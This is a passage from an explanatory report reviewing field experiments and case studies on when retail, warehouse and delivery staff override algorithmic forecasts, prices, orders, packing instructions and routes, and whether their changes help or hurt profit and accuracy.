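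The gains were very uneven. The researchers ranked the parts by gross margin (the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the margin on each unit) and divided them into ten equal groups. The top group produced 66% of the total gain, and the top two together produced 97%. These two groups also earned about 83% of the gross margin, so much of the concentration reflects how much money was at stake. But the amount at stake cannot explain why the merchants' changes reduced profit in three of the five lowest groups.

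If the retailer had accepted changes only for the top three groups, its gain would have been about 7% larger (roughly 5.3% instead of 4.92%), and merchants could have skipped 70% of the parts. The estimated gain is probably a little high, because the best groups were chosen after the results were known.

The evidence for motivation is weaker than it appears from the profit figures. Among established parts, merchants changed the forecasts of 82% of high-margin parts and 79% of low-margin ones, so they hardly neglected the low-margin parts. Their changes to the high-margin forecasts were larger, though, averaging about 17% against 13%.

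### Did the merchants have information, or only a habit?

Merchants could have improved the forecasts without knowing anything about particular parts. If the algorithm always forecast 5% too high, a merchant who cut every number by 5% would look well informed. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele separate the two possibilities with a short calculation. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is ε + η, and its variance is:

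variance after = variance of ε + variance of η + 2 × covariance of ε and η

An adjustment, η, always adds variance. It reduces the total variance only if it tends to lower the algorithm's numbers where they are too high and raise them where they are too low, which makes its covariance with the algorithm's error negative. To outweigh the added variance, that covariance must be below minus half the variance of η. A merchant with good information can fail this test by adjusting the numbers too much.

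In the trial, the variance of the adjustments was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. The net effect was a reduction of about 1,768 (2,361 − 2 × 2,065). The average adjustment was only 0.32 units, so the merchants were not applying the same correction to every part.

The same numbers indicate that the merchants overreacted only slightly. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, so on average about 8.7 of every ten units a merchant added or removed were justified. Shrinking every adjustment by 13% would have raised the reduction in variance only from 1,768 to about 1,806. These merchants judged the size of their changes far better than the planners in the company records whose large increases made the forecasts worse.

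### How a less accurate forecast can earn more

The calculation above concerns accuracy, but accuracy and profit did not always improve together in this trial. The next table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, so a few large misses count heavily. The researchers scaled it by the number of stores under review for each part.

| Parts | Error with the algorithm's forecast | Error with the merchants' changes | Statistically significant? |
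|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

Parts from large suppliers were among those where merchants added most profit, yet their forecasts did not become significantly more accurate.

Such a gap can arise when shortages and surpluses have unequal costs. For the cattle medicine, being 10 packs short costs 60, while being 15 over costs 30. The right safety margin should remove the advantage of forecasting high, but if the ordering program uses too low a shortage cost, a merchant who forecasts high will partly correct the error.

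The more important reason here is probably that an accuracy score gives errors on cheap and expensive parts the same weight. For example, a merchant might change the forecasts for an alternator and a fuse, each of which would have missed by 10 units. The changes reduce the alternator's miss to 6 and increase the fuse's to 16, so the average miss rises from 10 to 11. But if each unit of error costs 60 for the alternator and 1 for the fuse, the merchant has saved 240 and lost 6.

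The results for parts from large suppliers fit this account. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele split these parts by margin. In the high-margin half, profit rose clearly and accuracy improved, but the accuracy gain was significant only at the 10% level. In the low-margin half, neither changed significantly. A retailer that looked only at average accuracy across all parts from large suppliers would have concluded that the merchants were adding nothing.

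### Why did one trial favour the software and the other the merchants?

| | 2020 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The final decision to drop a part | The forecast that the algorithm used |
| What the researchers randomised | Stores, separately for each part | Parts |
| Parts in the main analysis | 4,397, all flagged for removal | 17,476 |
| Effect of the merchants' changes on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
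| Where they helped most | Growth-stage parts | High-margin parts, growth-stage parts, large suppliers |
| Where they did harm | Mature and declining parts | Some groups of low-margin parts |

An obvious explanation is that merchants changed the algorithm's output in 2020 and its input in 2025. Someone who overrides an output discards the whole calculation, including the parts they don't dispute. Suppose that holding one unit of a part for a year costs a store 10 and selling it earns 20, so stocking it is worthwhile only where the chance of a sale is above 50%. The software estimates the chance at 20% in 60 stores and 40% in the other 40, and recommends dropping the part everywhere. A merchant then hears from the supplier, correctly, that demand will be 50% higher, which makes the true chances 30% and 60%.

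If the merchant responds by keeping the part in all 100 stores, the 40 better stores gain 2 each and the other 60 lose 4 each, for a net loss of 160. If the merchant instead uses the same information to raise the forecast by half, the algorithm keeps the part only in the 40 better stores, and the retailer gains 80.

This mechanism is plausible, but the trials also differed in which parts they covered. The 2020 analysis included only parts that the software recommended removing, and parts that sell poorly earn little gross margin. In the 2025 trial, low-margin parts were the ones on which merchants did no good or did harm. The two results may therefore agree more than their opposite signs suggest, because the first trial may have covered mainly the kind of part on which merchants lose money.

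In the 2020 trial, merchants could also override the software only by keeping a part it would drop, so they had no chance to show good judgement by dropping one. A merchant who was generally reluctant to give up products would do badly in such a test. In 2025, by contrast, merchants could raise or lower a forecast.

The share of new parts is a less promising explanation for the merchants' better result, because only 521 of the 17,476 parts in the 2025 trial, or about 3%, were in the growth stage. Even among established parts, the merchants' changes raised profit where margins were high.

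Neither trial randomly assigned the same kinds of parts to both arrangements, which a company would have to do to isolate the effect of input and output. The comparison between the two trials is therefore suggestive at best.

Two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, show that people can also earn money by overriding an algorithm. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, studied discounts that an algorithm sets each week for each product and country. Category managers could replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one, but it had to be the same in every country. Their changes covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

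The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only the managers' prices that the company expected to do badly, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. Blocking these overrides at random increased profit, especially for those with the worst predictions. The second experiment covered 650,000 products from the whole range, in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. The overrides with good predictions had increased profit.

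If Zalando had stopped after the first experiment, it might have concluded that its managers' judgement was costing it money. The company had deliberately chosen an unrepresentative sample of overrides to limit its commercial risk, and the average result changed when it tested a representative one. A retailer that tests only the parts its software recommends removing may be making a similar selection unintentionally. Pricing decisions also differ from stock decisions in other ways. For example, a discount can raise revenue without raising profit.

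### How many steps should people review?

All these trials compared human changes with no changes. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that varied how much of the forecasting process people took part in. The researchers worked with a multinational maker of consumer goods and one of its largest customers, an online retailer in China. The trial covered all 1,888 SKUs that the retailer bought from the manufacturer and ran for 50 weeks up to April 2020.

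A machine-learning system produced the forecasts in six steps, using past demand, planned promotions and the retailer's own 13-week demand figures. The researchers randomly assigned each SKU to one of three arrangements for the whole period:

- **Automation** (873 SKUs): nobody intervened in any step.
- **Adjustable automation** (746 SKUs): forecasters could intervene in two main steps. In one, the system estimated how much of national demand would come from this retailer and each region. In the other, it decided how much weight to give the company's forecast and how much to give the retailer's.
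- **Augmentation** (269 SKUs): forecasters worked with the system in all six steps. The researchers kept this group small because of the extra work.

Fifteen forecasters, each a specialist in certain product categories, did the human part of the forecasting. They did not know about the experimental conditions. The researchers compared forecast errors in week 50 for innovative products, launched less than six months earlier, and established ones. They treated innovative products as having uncertain demand. The two-week and 13-week forecasts use different error formulas, so the figures below can be compared within each row but not between a two-week row and a 13-week row.

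| Products and horizon | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Innovative, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

For established products, full human involvement halved the error in forecasts made 13 weeks ahead. In forecasts made two weeks ahead, intervening in the two main steps worked best, and intervening in all six was no better than leaving the system alone. For innovative products, full involvement roughly doubled the error at both horizons, and the difference between automation and adjustable automation was too small to distinguish from chance.

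Revilla and colleagues think that people mistake random variation for a signal when they have little history. They also think that people tend to tinker with forecasts over short horizons, but can use what they know about a product's life cycle and the company's plans over longer ones. The trial measured errors rather than the forecasters' reasoning, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

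The finding on new products appears to contradict both car-parts trials, in which merchants did best with parts that had little history. The difference may be due to what people knew. Car-parts merchants could ask a manufacturer how a new part was selling elsewhere, but the consumer-goods system already used the retailer's demand figures and promotion plans, which would otherwise have been the forecasters' best private information. A short sales history makes the software's forecast weaker, but it is a reason to override only if the person has a better source. The choice of outcome measure does not explain the difference, because in the 2025 trial the merchants' changes also cut the squared error for growth-stage parts by about 60%.

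The result for innovative products also rests on few cases. About 27% of the SKUs were new, so if they were spread evenly across the groups, only about 73 were in the augmentation group. The researchers analysed a single week near the end of the trial, in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting shopping and deliveries in China.

Ma's MIT master's thesis, *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (2020), describes the same project but includes another group of SKUs whose forecasts people adjusted entirely by hand. Compared with that group, every arrangement that used the new system improved both forecast accuracy and the retailer's stock levels by at least 47%. Results were best overall when people intervened in the main steps, with gains of 53% in short-term accuracy, 64% in long-term accuracy and 70% in inventory. They were worse when people intervened in all the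 steps, which Ma attributes to heavy overriding.

Ma was also one of the four researchers on the 2023 paper, so the thesis is not independent confirmation. It does help in judging how much the disagreement over human involvement matters, because at this company, moving from manual work to any of the three arrangements brought a large improvement.

### A new ordering system in convenience stores

Some studies that researchers call field experiments did not randomise the overrides. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced a system for recommending orders in some stores but not others. Their abstract does not say that the chain chose the stores at random. If it chose them for other reasons, such as having keen managers, those reasons could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

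The system used a simple moving average, which is the average of sales over a recent period. Stores with the system ordered earlier and in smaller quantities. Their service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and their managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Sales and revenue did not fall.

Managers could change any recommendation. With popular items, they often ordered before the system proposed an order or increased the quantity. In interviews, they said they expected rises in demand that the system had not yet detected. With slow sellers, they tended to postpone orders because they feared being left with the stock. Li and colleagues conclude that this discretion complemented the software, and that a small retailer can do well with a basic algorithm if managers are free to correct it.

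The study doesn't show how managers' discretion affected the result, though, because no group of stores had to follow the recommendations. It compared a system that allowed overrides with no system. The 2.9% could have been higher or lower if managers had accepted every recommended order.

Liang Xu had earlier given a less favourable account in a talk, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, apparently about the same experiment. Managers constantly delayed orders when the system recommended one, rushed to order when it did not, and inflated the quantities. They also complied least when the algorithm was most precise and most when it was least precise, which Xu called a "compliance trap". A likely cause is that managers see no need for advice when demand is steady, because it seems easy to predict, though this is also when the software predicts well. They turn to the software when demand is erratic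 and its forecasts are poor.

Both accounts can be true if managers' changes helped when demand for popular goods rose suddenly but did harm where demand was steady. Only a trial in which managers at some stores could not change the automated orders could measure the net effect of their changes.

### Alibaba's buyers and its algorithm

Buyers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had traditionally received recommendations from algorithms and could ignore them. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new system in which the algorithm's order was final. The system used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how to order from the results of many decisions. It also learned how suppliers behaved, including how long they took to deliver and how much of an order they sent.

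The algorithm had fewer stockouts than the human buyers while keeping less stock. This is harder than achieving either alone, since any buyer can prevent stockouts by ordering more. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, the researchers saw human buyers place panic orders. Such orders contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which a moderate change in what shoppers buy causes much larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. The algorithm detected the change in suppliers' deliveries and reduced the problem.

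*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) calls Liu and colleagues' comparison of human buyers and AI replenishment a field experiment, but their abstract cites only evidence that the algorithm did better and does not mention random assignment. If Alibaba gave the algorithm products that were easier to manage, the comparison would overstate its advantage. Alibaba also introduced the algorithm and removed the buyers' right to overrule it at the same time, so buyers who had the same algorithm but could reject its orders might have done better or worse than the binding system. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

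Alibaba has since extended this kind of ordering with a version that gives the algorithm less freedom. Its developers built in a principle from inventory theory, ordering up to a target stock level, which made training faster and the orders easier to understand. Columbia Business School reports that AI works best with such limits, because systems without them often make counterintuitive decisions and need endless tuning. By October 2025, Alibaba had deployed the new version at full scale. Human knowledge still influenced the orders, but through the design of the system rather than a buyer's review of particular orders.

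Buyers still did some of the work. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* presents the research as a case for calmer ordering in a crisis, but Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth that suppliers may share inside information that an algorithmic model cannot capture. Products with frequent promotions and price changes also needed people to coordinate orders with marketing.

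## How do store managers, warehouse workers and drivers respond to automated instructions?

The merchants and buyers in these trials worked at head offices, whereas store managers, packers and drivers handle the goods themselves. They can see that a shelf is full or that a coat will squash into a smaller box, and awkward instructions take them more time and effort to follow. They may therefore override an instruction because they have information the software lacks, or simply because they want an easier day.

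### Store orders and the work of filling shelves

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined replenishment software that did not account for the staff time needed to carry deliveries to the shelves. The data covered 19,417 combinations of an item and a store in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers consistently moved orders forward from peak days to quieter ones.

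Suppose the software proposes 20 cases for Tuesday and 60 for Friday, and the staff can comfortably shelve 40 a day. A manager who moves 20 of Friday's cases to Tuesday gets two deliveries of 40. Those 20 cases spend three extra days in the store, but the staff don't have to rush on Friday and the shelves are fuller before the weekend.

The changes followed a pattern. The size of a case relative to sales, the shelf space, the variety of products and the uncertainty of demand all helped to explain which orders the managers moved. Van Donselaar and colleagues infer that the managers were allowing for handling costs and for the extra sales that come from better-stocked shelves. (The convenience-store managers in Li and colleagues' study ordered early for another reason, an expected rise in demand.)

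The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same number of days' stock. The managers were right that the software ignored a real cost, but they allowed for it less consistently than a program could.

### Ordering less after running out

Other changes that store employees make to automated orders are harder to defend. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä examined 20,787 daily ordering decisions for packaged meat and chilled ready meals in three stores of an upmarket European chain. Within each store, each product group was managed by one employee, who could change any order the software proposed. After a product had run out, these employees were more likely to order less than the software proposed.

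The researchers attribute this to censorship bias, which means mistaking recorded sales for demand after a stockout. Suppose a store sells all 12 portions of a ready meal by two o'clock. The software estimates that 20 would have sold and proposes an order to match. The employee sees sales of 12, thinks the proposal is too high and cuts it, so the meal sells out again.

When there had been no stockout in the previous week, employees cut 14.6% of the proposed orders and raised 6.1%. After a stockout, they cut 20.7% and raised 3.5%. The difference shrinks after controlling for other influences, with a recent stockout adding 1.9 percentage points to the chance of a cut. The average chance was 8.6%, which also counts days when the software proposed no order. Employees reacted more strongly to proposals that were large compared with the past week's orders. This fits anchoring, the habit of judging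 a new number against a familiar one.

In the researchers' model, the chance of another stockout is 37% when a cut follows a recent stockout, while the chance of a stockout after other cuts is 15%. Most of this 22-point gap exists because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again, whatever anyone orders. Based on the model's coefficients, this alone would raise the chance from 15% to about 31%, so only about 6 points reflect the extra harm of cutting soon after a stockout.

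Özdemir and Tenhiälä also calculated what would have happened if the software had blocked some of the cuts. In two other stores of the chain, employees made 842 cuts, and 154 of them led to stockouts. Blocking only the cuts within a week of a stockout would have stopped 128 cuts, 51 of which had led to stockouts. The extra profit would have been a little over four times the extra cost of stock. A rule against all small cuts would have prevented 111 stockouts but blocked 549 cuts and cost more than it earned.

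These figures come from replaying old orders. They leave out customers who bought another ready meal when one was missing, which would lower the cost of stockouts, and any lasting annoyance to customers, which would raise it.

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups: one could not override the software's restocking orders, one could override them freely, and one could cut at most two orders per machine. Free overrides lowered stock by 1.95% and sales by 1.19%. The two-order limit lowered stock by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers chose better products to cut.

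A worker who can make unlimited cuts to orders has no reason to save them for the products where they matter most. Cutting an order may also leave the worker with less to carry, so some of the unlimited cuts may have had little to do with demand. The limit worked best for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for products in their growth stage. The car-parts merchants also did well with growth-stage products.

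### Zara's clearance prices

At the fashion retailer Zara, the software was designed for a different goal than managers were used to. Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager for each country sets the prices, usually every week. Managers had traditionally cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or to merge two groups of products at a single price. Company rules required merged groups to stay together, so each merger left fewer prices to set.

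In 2008, Zara tested software that recommended the prices with the highest expected revenue, and clearance revenue in two countries rose by 5.8%. The company then introduced the software elsewhere and left the final decision to the managers of each country. Their pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that many did not. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

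Managers often cut prices when the software recommended no change. The median recommended markdown in a week was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9%. Selling all the stock can bring in less money, even though it feels like success. For example, a store with 100 coats left might take in 3,500 euros by selling 70 at 50 euros each, but only 3,000 euros by selling all 100 at 30 euros each.

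The pattern of overrides matches the old rule. For each extra week that the stock was likely to last, the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point in both types of country. Each additional price group, which meant another price to set, raised the chance of an override by 2.6 points in countries with Zara's own stores and lowered it by 1.5 points in franchise countries, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers were more willing to hand a heavy workload to the software. The managers of Zara's own stores all worked at its Spanish headquarters, where they may have wanted to prove themselves to their colleagues.

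The software's screen may have encouraged managers to keep using the old rule, because Zara had modelled the screen on the earlier reports, which emphasised stock and speed of sales. In summer 2011 the company added clearance revenue so far, as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. This had no significant effect on how often managers accepted recommendations. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the countries with Zara's own stores.

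The explanation is plausible, because a score of 43 means little to a manager who doesn't know whether 43 is good. But Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so the researchers had to use the own-store countries as a comparison group, even though managers there also saw the new screen and had helped to design it. The estimate is too low if the screen influenced those managers too, and it could be too high if something else changed in the franchise countries in 2012.

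Acceptance rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had accepted the most. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca see the first result as evidence that the screen helped most where it was most needed. Some of this convergence would have happened anyway, because managers with unusually high or low acceptance rates in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. Even after both changes, managers accepted fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

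### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses received instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm was designed to minimize empty space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers did not follow the instructions for 5.8% of packages. When packers changed the box, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, and packing then took about 50% longer, according to Imdahl's (2023) lecture slides, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*.

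Sun and colleagues divide these departures into two types. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the algorithm does not and finds a better solution. For example, a padded jacket may be bulky in the product data, but the packer can squash it flat. In a complexity deviation, the packer cannot carry out the instruction exactly, or does not want to. Eight items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and a packer who doesn't find it quickly will use a bigger box.

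Özdemir and Tenhiälä note that Sun and colleagues interpret a switch to a smaller box as an information deviation, meaning that the packer is using information the algorithm lacks. But the direction of a switch is only a rough guide to its cause. A packer who chooses a larger box because a vase needs padding is also using information that the algorithm may not have.

The researchers used machine learning to predict for which packages a packer was likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make packers more obedient. In the version on Imdahl's slides, the algorithm recommends the larger box from the start, so the packer doesn't waste time on the small box first.

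In the trial, Alibaba randomly assigned customer orders to the old or the new algorithm. The trial lasted two weeks in August and September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a Northwestern University abstract by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). In the published version, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% among the packages that the new algorithm targeted (the abstract gives 30.1% and 24.5%), and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

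Switching fell partly because a packer who uses the larger box no longer counts as switching if the screen already shows that box. The fall in packing time is better evidence that behaviour changed, because counting the same choices differently would not make anyone faster.

The new algorithm saves time but uses more cardboard. Under the old algorithm, packers did not move to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm recommends larger boxes for most of them, some goods now travel in bigger boxes than they need. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the few seconds of labour saved cost more than the larger box and the space it takes up in a van.

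### When an algorithm hands out the work

Warehouse pickers, who collect the goods for each order, have less to decide. They collect about 20 items from a list, then get the next list. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) examined whether it matters to pickers who gives them the list.

A 15-day trial took place in an Alibaba warehouse in 2019. Half of the workers received their lists from a person. The other half scanned a barcode and got a list from a machine that seemed to rely on an algorithm. The same rule actually assigned the lists in both groups, so neither group had easier work. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the trial included 50 hourly-paid workers and nearly 4,500 lists.

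Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer than the other workers did. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average worker in this group found the process fairer than about five in six of the others did. They also picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently, depending on the analysis. The difference lasted beyond the first day, and the workers who cared most about fairness had the largest gains. A second trial with other workers gave similar results.

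This is a large effect for such a small change, and its exact size is uncertain because each group had 25 workers. Before the trial, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, so both arrangements were new. It is therefore unclear whether the machine made people work faster or a supervisor who appeared to choose their lists made them work more slowly. A company that replaces a pile of paper with a scanner may not see a 16% gain.

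Findings from other workplaces and laboratories are mixed. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) attributes this partly to the difficulty of imitating real AI management in a laboratory. It also notes that productivity tends to rise when workers value consistency and expect a human manager to be biased.

Managers may be less willing to accept software that takes over decisions they used to make. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (July 2026) summarised a Business Insider report on staffing software that Amazon was testing. The software checked staffing every few minutes and flagged workers to move to busier parts of the warehouse. According to internal documents and messages, managers were overriding, disabling or working around it, and Amazon planned stricter enforcement. The report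 does not show whether the managers' own staffing decisions were better than the software's.

### A dispatcher that turns out to be a chatbot

Truck drivers responded differently from the pickers when they learned that they were dealing with a machine. Xu and others (2024) ran a randomised trial with more than 11,000 drivers, in which a voice chatbot spoke for a logistics dispatcher. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that drivers engaged less with the chatbot when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. The drop was smaller when it used interjections and filler words, as people do in conversation.

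The researchers attribute the drop to algorithm aversion, the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. The drivers and the pickers may also have reacted differently because their tasks differ. A picker only needs a fair list, and an algorithm assigns work without favouritism. A driver talking to a dispatcher may want to ask about the load or negotiate, and may doubt that a chatbot can help with either.

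The trial measured engagement, so a driver who ended the call early may still have made a sensible decision about the job. It also tested an older generation of chatbots, since submissions to the journal's special issue closed in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched. Drivers who now talk to machines every day might react less strongly to the disclosure or expect more of the conversation.

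A second study in the same issue concerned a ride-hailing company that recommended where drivers should wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. A driver could doubt a particular recommendation for either reason without disliking algorithms in general.

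### Drivers who leave the planned route

Routing software usually searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of stops. A driver may know that parents block a school street every morning, or that an office receptionist doesn't arrive until nine. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) contains planned and actual sequences of stops from a logistics company in two countries. It reports that drivers frequently departed from the plan based on what they knew.

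Many departures from automated instructions seem to be small. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Yu (2025) found that couriers often deviated from the suggested path but that most stayed close to it. The complexity of the path and the density of the district had the most influence on whether they deviated.

*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) used 6,112 routes by Amazon drivers in the United States to learn how they order their stops, and tested the result on another 3,072. Drivers tended to group stops by zone and work through the zones in an organised way, even though this did not give the shortest travel time. A model that learned rules about zones predicted new routes better than models that learned only the cost of travelling between pairs of stops.

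The study compared the drivers' routes with a calculated shortest tour, not with on-screen instructions, so it cannot show how often drivers disobeyed instructions. But the habit may well be sensible. For example, the fastest tour might save four minutes of driving by leaving a zone after six parcels and returning later for the last three. Parking a second time and searching the van again for those three parcels would soon use up the four minutes. The driver's route would still rank as worse in a model that only includes travel time.

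Several researchers have tried to predict when drivers will deviate from planned routes. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025) compared three types of neural network on more than 20,000 routes from a Norwegian logistics company. Its predictions were 19% more accurate than existing methods. In an MIT student project on a large soft-drink company's deliveries, Li and Phillips predicted whether drivers would deviate and were right 71% of the time in Mexico and 84% in the United States. Postcodes were very useful in making these predictions, which suggests that particular places prompt drivers to change the plan.

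Such accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how often drivers change routes. If they changed 80% of them, a program that always predicted a change would be right 80% of the time.

Li and Phillips come closest to measuring whether drivers' changes help. On routes with many customers, drivers were more likely to deviate and to make the route longer, and Li and Phillips advise companies to concentrate on these routes. But a longer route can be better if the driver avoids a traffic jam or arrives when someone is in to sign for the goods. None of these studies randomly required some drivers to follow the plan, so they provide much better evidence of where drivers deviate than of how much the deviations help or harm.

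### Why these tasks differ from forecasting

Override rates in stores and warehouses vary as widely as those for forecasts.

| Task | Who decides | Share of recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance prices, Zara franchises, winter 2010 | Country managers | 53.6% |
| Clearance prices, Zara's own stores, winter 2010 | Country managers | 39.0% |
| Orders for packaged meat and ready meals, European supermarkets | Store employees | 21% |
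| Packing instructions, Alibaba | Packers | 5.8% |

Effort probably explains some of the difference. A manager can change a price or a forecast in seconds at a desk. A packer who changes to a larger box takes about 50% longer to finish the package, so packers have a good reason to follow a workable instruction. A store manager, however, can make the work easier by changing the instructions to spread deliveries over the week. The companies also differ in many other ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of effort.

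These workers usually get feedback sooner than people who make monthly forecasts, but it is often incomplete. A packer learns within seconds whether the items fit. Supermarket employees who order too many ready meals see the leftovers within days, but when they order too few, they don't see the customers who found an empty shelf, so they learn to fear surplus more than shortage. A driver who departs from the planned route knows when the round ended but never finds out how long the planned route would have taken, and can follow the same habit for years without knowing whether it saves time.

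Workers' knowledge of the physical side of the job also tends to stay true for longer than a planner's news about the market. News that a rival's factory has closed is no longer useful after a few months, but a shelf holds the same number of cases every week and a padded jacket always squashes flat. When staff keep overriding the software for a lasting reason, the company can add the missing fact to the software, as van Donselaar and colleagues did with the handling work. A single entry in the routing program can record that the farm gate stays locked until noon, so a driver covering the round for a colleague on holiday will know about it too.

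## Why do planners change forecasts when they have no new information?

Planners make many changes to forecasts without a reason that a colleague could check. Company records contain only the numbers, so they don't include the planners' reasons. Fildes and Goodwin looked for those reasons at the British pharmaceutical company by comparing what managers believed about their forecasting with what they did. Over about six months, the research team observed two review meetings, interviewed seven members of staff, questioned two of the software's developers and collected more than 3,000 forecasts along with the sales that followed. The researchers returned fourteen years later to see what had changed.

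### A forecasting system that did little of the forecasting

The managers believed they were making extensive use of their software. A group of middle managers had picked it over two alternatives by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use. Marketing and sales staff especially liked how easily they could change its forecasts. One logistics manager called it "the best available", and managers felt it had made their forecasts more accurate, though they had no figures to support this.

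Few of the logistics managers knew how the forecasting software worked. They had no training in statistical forecasting and very little in the software, and its manual had been missing for a long time. Yet the company had adopted Six Sigma, a data-driven method for removing defects from a process, and had chosen forecasting as one of its projects because the work took so long and its accuracy was in doubt. The managers hoped to make better use of their market intelligence, but none of them proposed using the software differently. When a researcher suggested a model built around product life cycles, they were sceptical, even though they had justified many of their changes to the software's forecasts by saying that it could not follow a life cycle.

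The review meetings were supposed to add market intelligence to the software's forecast, but forecasters had often already reworked that forecast by hand. They sometimes included market intelligence in their baseline, and people in the meetings changed forecasts because of recent sales, which the baseline already reflected.

Fildes and Goodwin found a median error of 14.8% for their simulated automatic forecasts and 14.5% for the forecasters' reworked versions, so the reworking made almost no difference to accuracy. The company's own software may have been somewhat more accurate than the simulation, which had only 24 months of data for each product.

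The meetings reduced the error more, from a median of 17.3% to 14.3%. This was apparently for a different selection of forecasts, since the starting error was higher. But only 51.3% of the meetings' adjustments helped, and the gains came from lowering forecasts, as in other companies. The people at the meetings evidently had some useful information, but they also made many changes without any.

### Why nobody stopped it

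The process lasted because everyone got something from it. The software's vendor could sell the same standard methods to many customers and leave them to pay for adapting the forecasts by hand. Customers who had changed a forecast were also less likely to blame the software when the forecast was wrong. The logistics managers could refit a trend line until it looked credible to colleagues who expected an explanation for every movement. Product managers gained prestige by showing how well they knew their markets, and senior managers received timely figures from what looked like a modern system.

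The company had no evidence against this arrangement because nobody there had compared the automatic forecasts with the reworked ones. A comparison could have shown that the whole reworking stage added almost nothing.

Change eventually came from the parent company, whose regions used a mixture of methods and software. In 2011 it set up a central team to coordinate them, and in 2013 it chose a system from SAP, a large supplier of business software, for every region. The company mainly wanted to standardise, and it did not compare the accuracy of competing algorithms before choosing.

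The new software stopped planners from changing its parameters but still let them adjust its forecasts. A manager who led the change described the forecasts for established products as 70% statistics and 30% judgement. The manager estimated that errors had fallen by about seven percentage points, but had no data to show it. The British managers had once believed in their old system on similar grounds.

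### Reading patterns into noise

Some changes in the company's sales did have a hidden cause. Customers could buy its medicines from overseas subsidiaries, usually at a lower price, and the British managers took time to find out how much had been bought this way. Because they could explain some changes, they may have found it easier to believe that they could explain nearly all of them. A product manager, as the acknowledged expert, would also have found it awkward to admit not knowing why sales had fallen. Once someone had suggested a cause, the fall looked predictable in hindsight.

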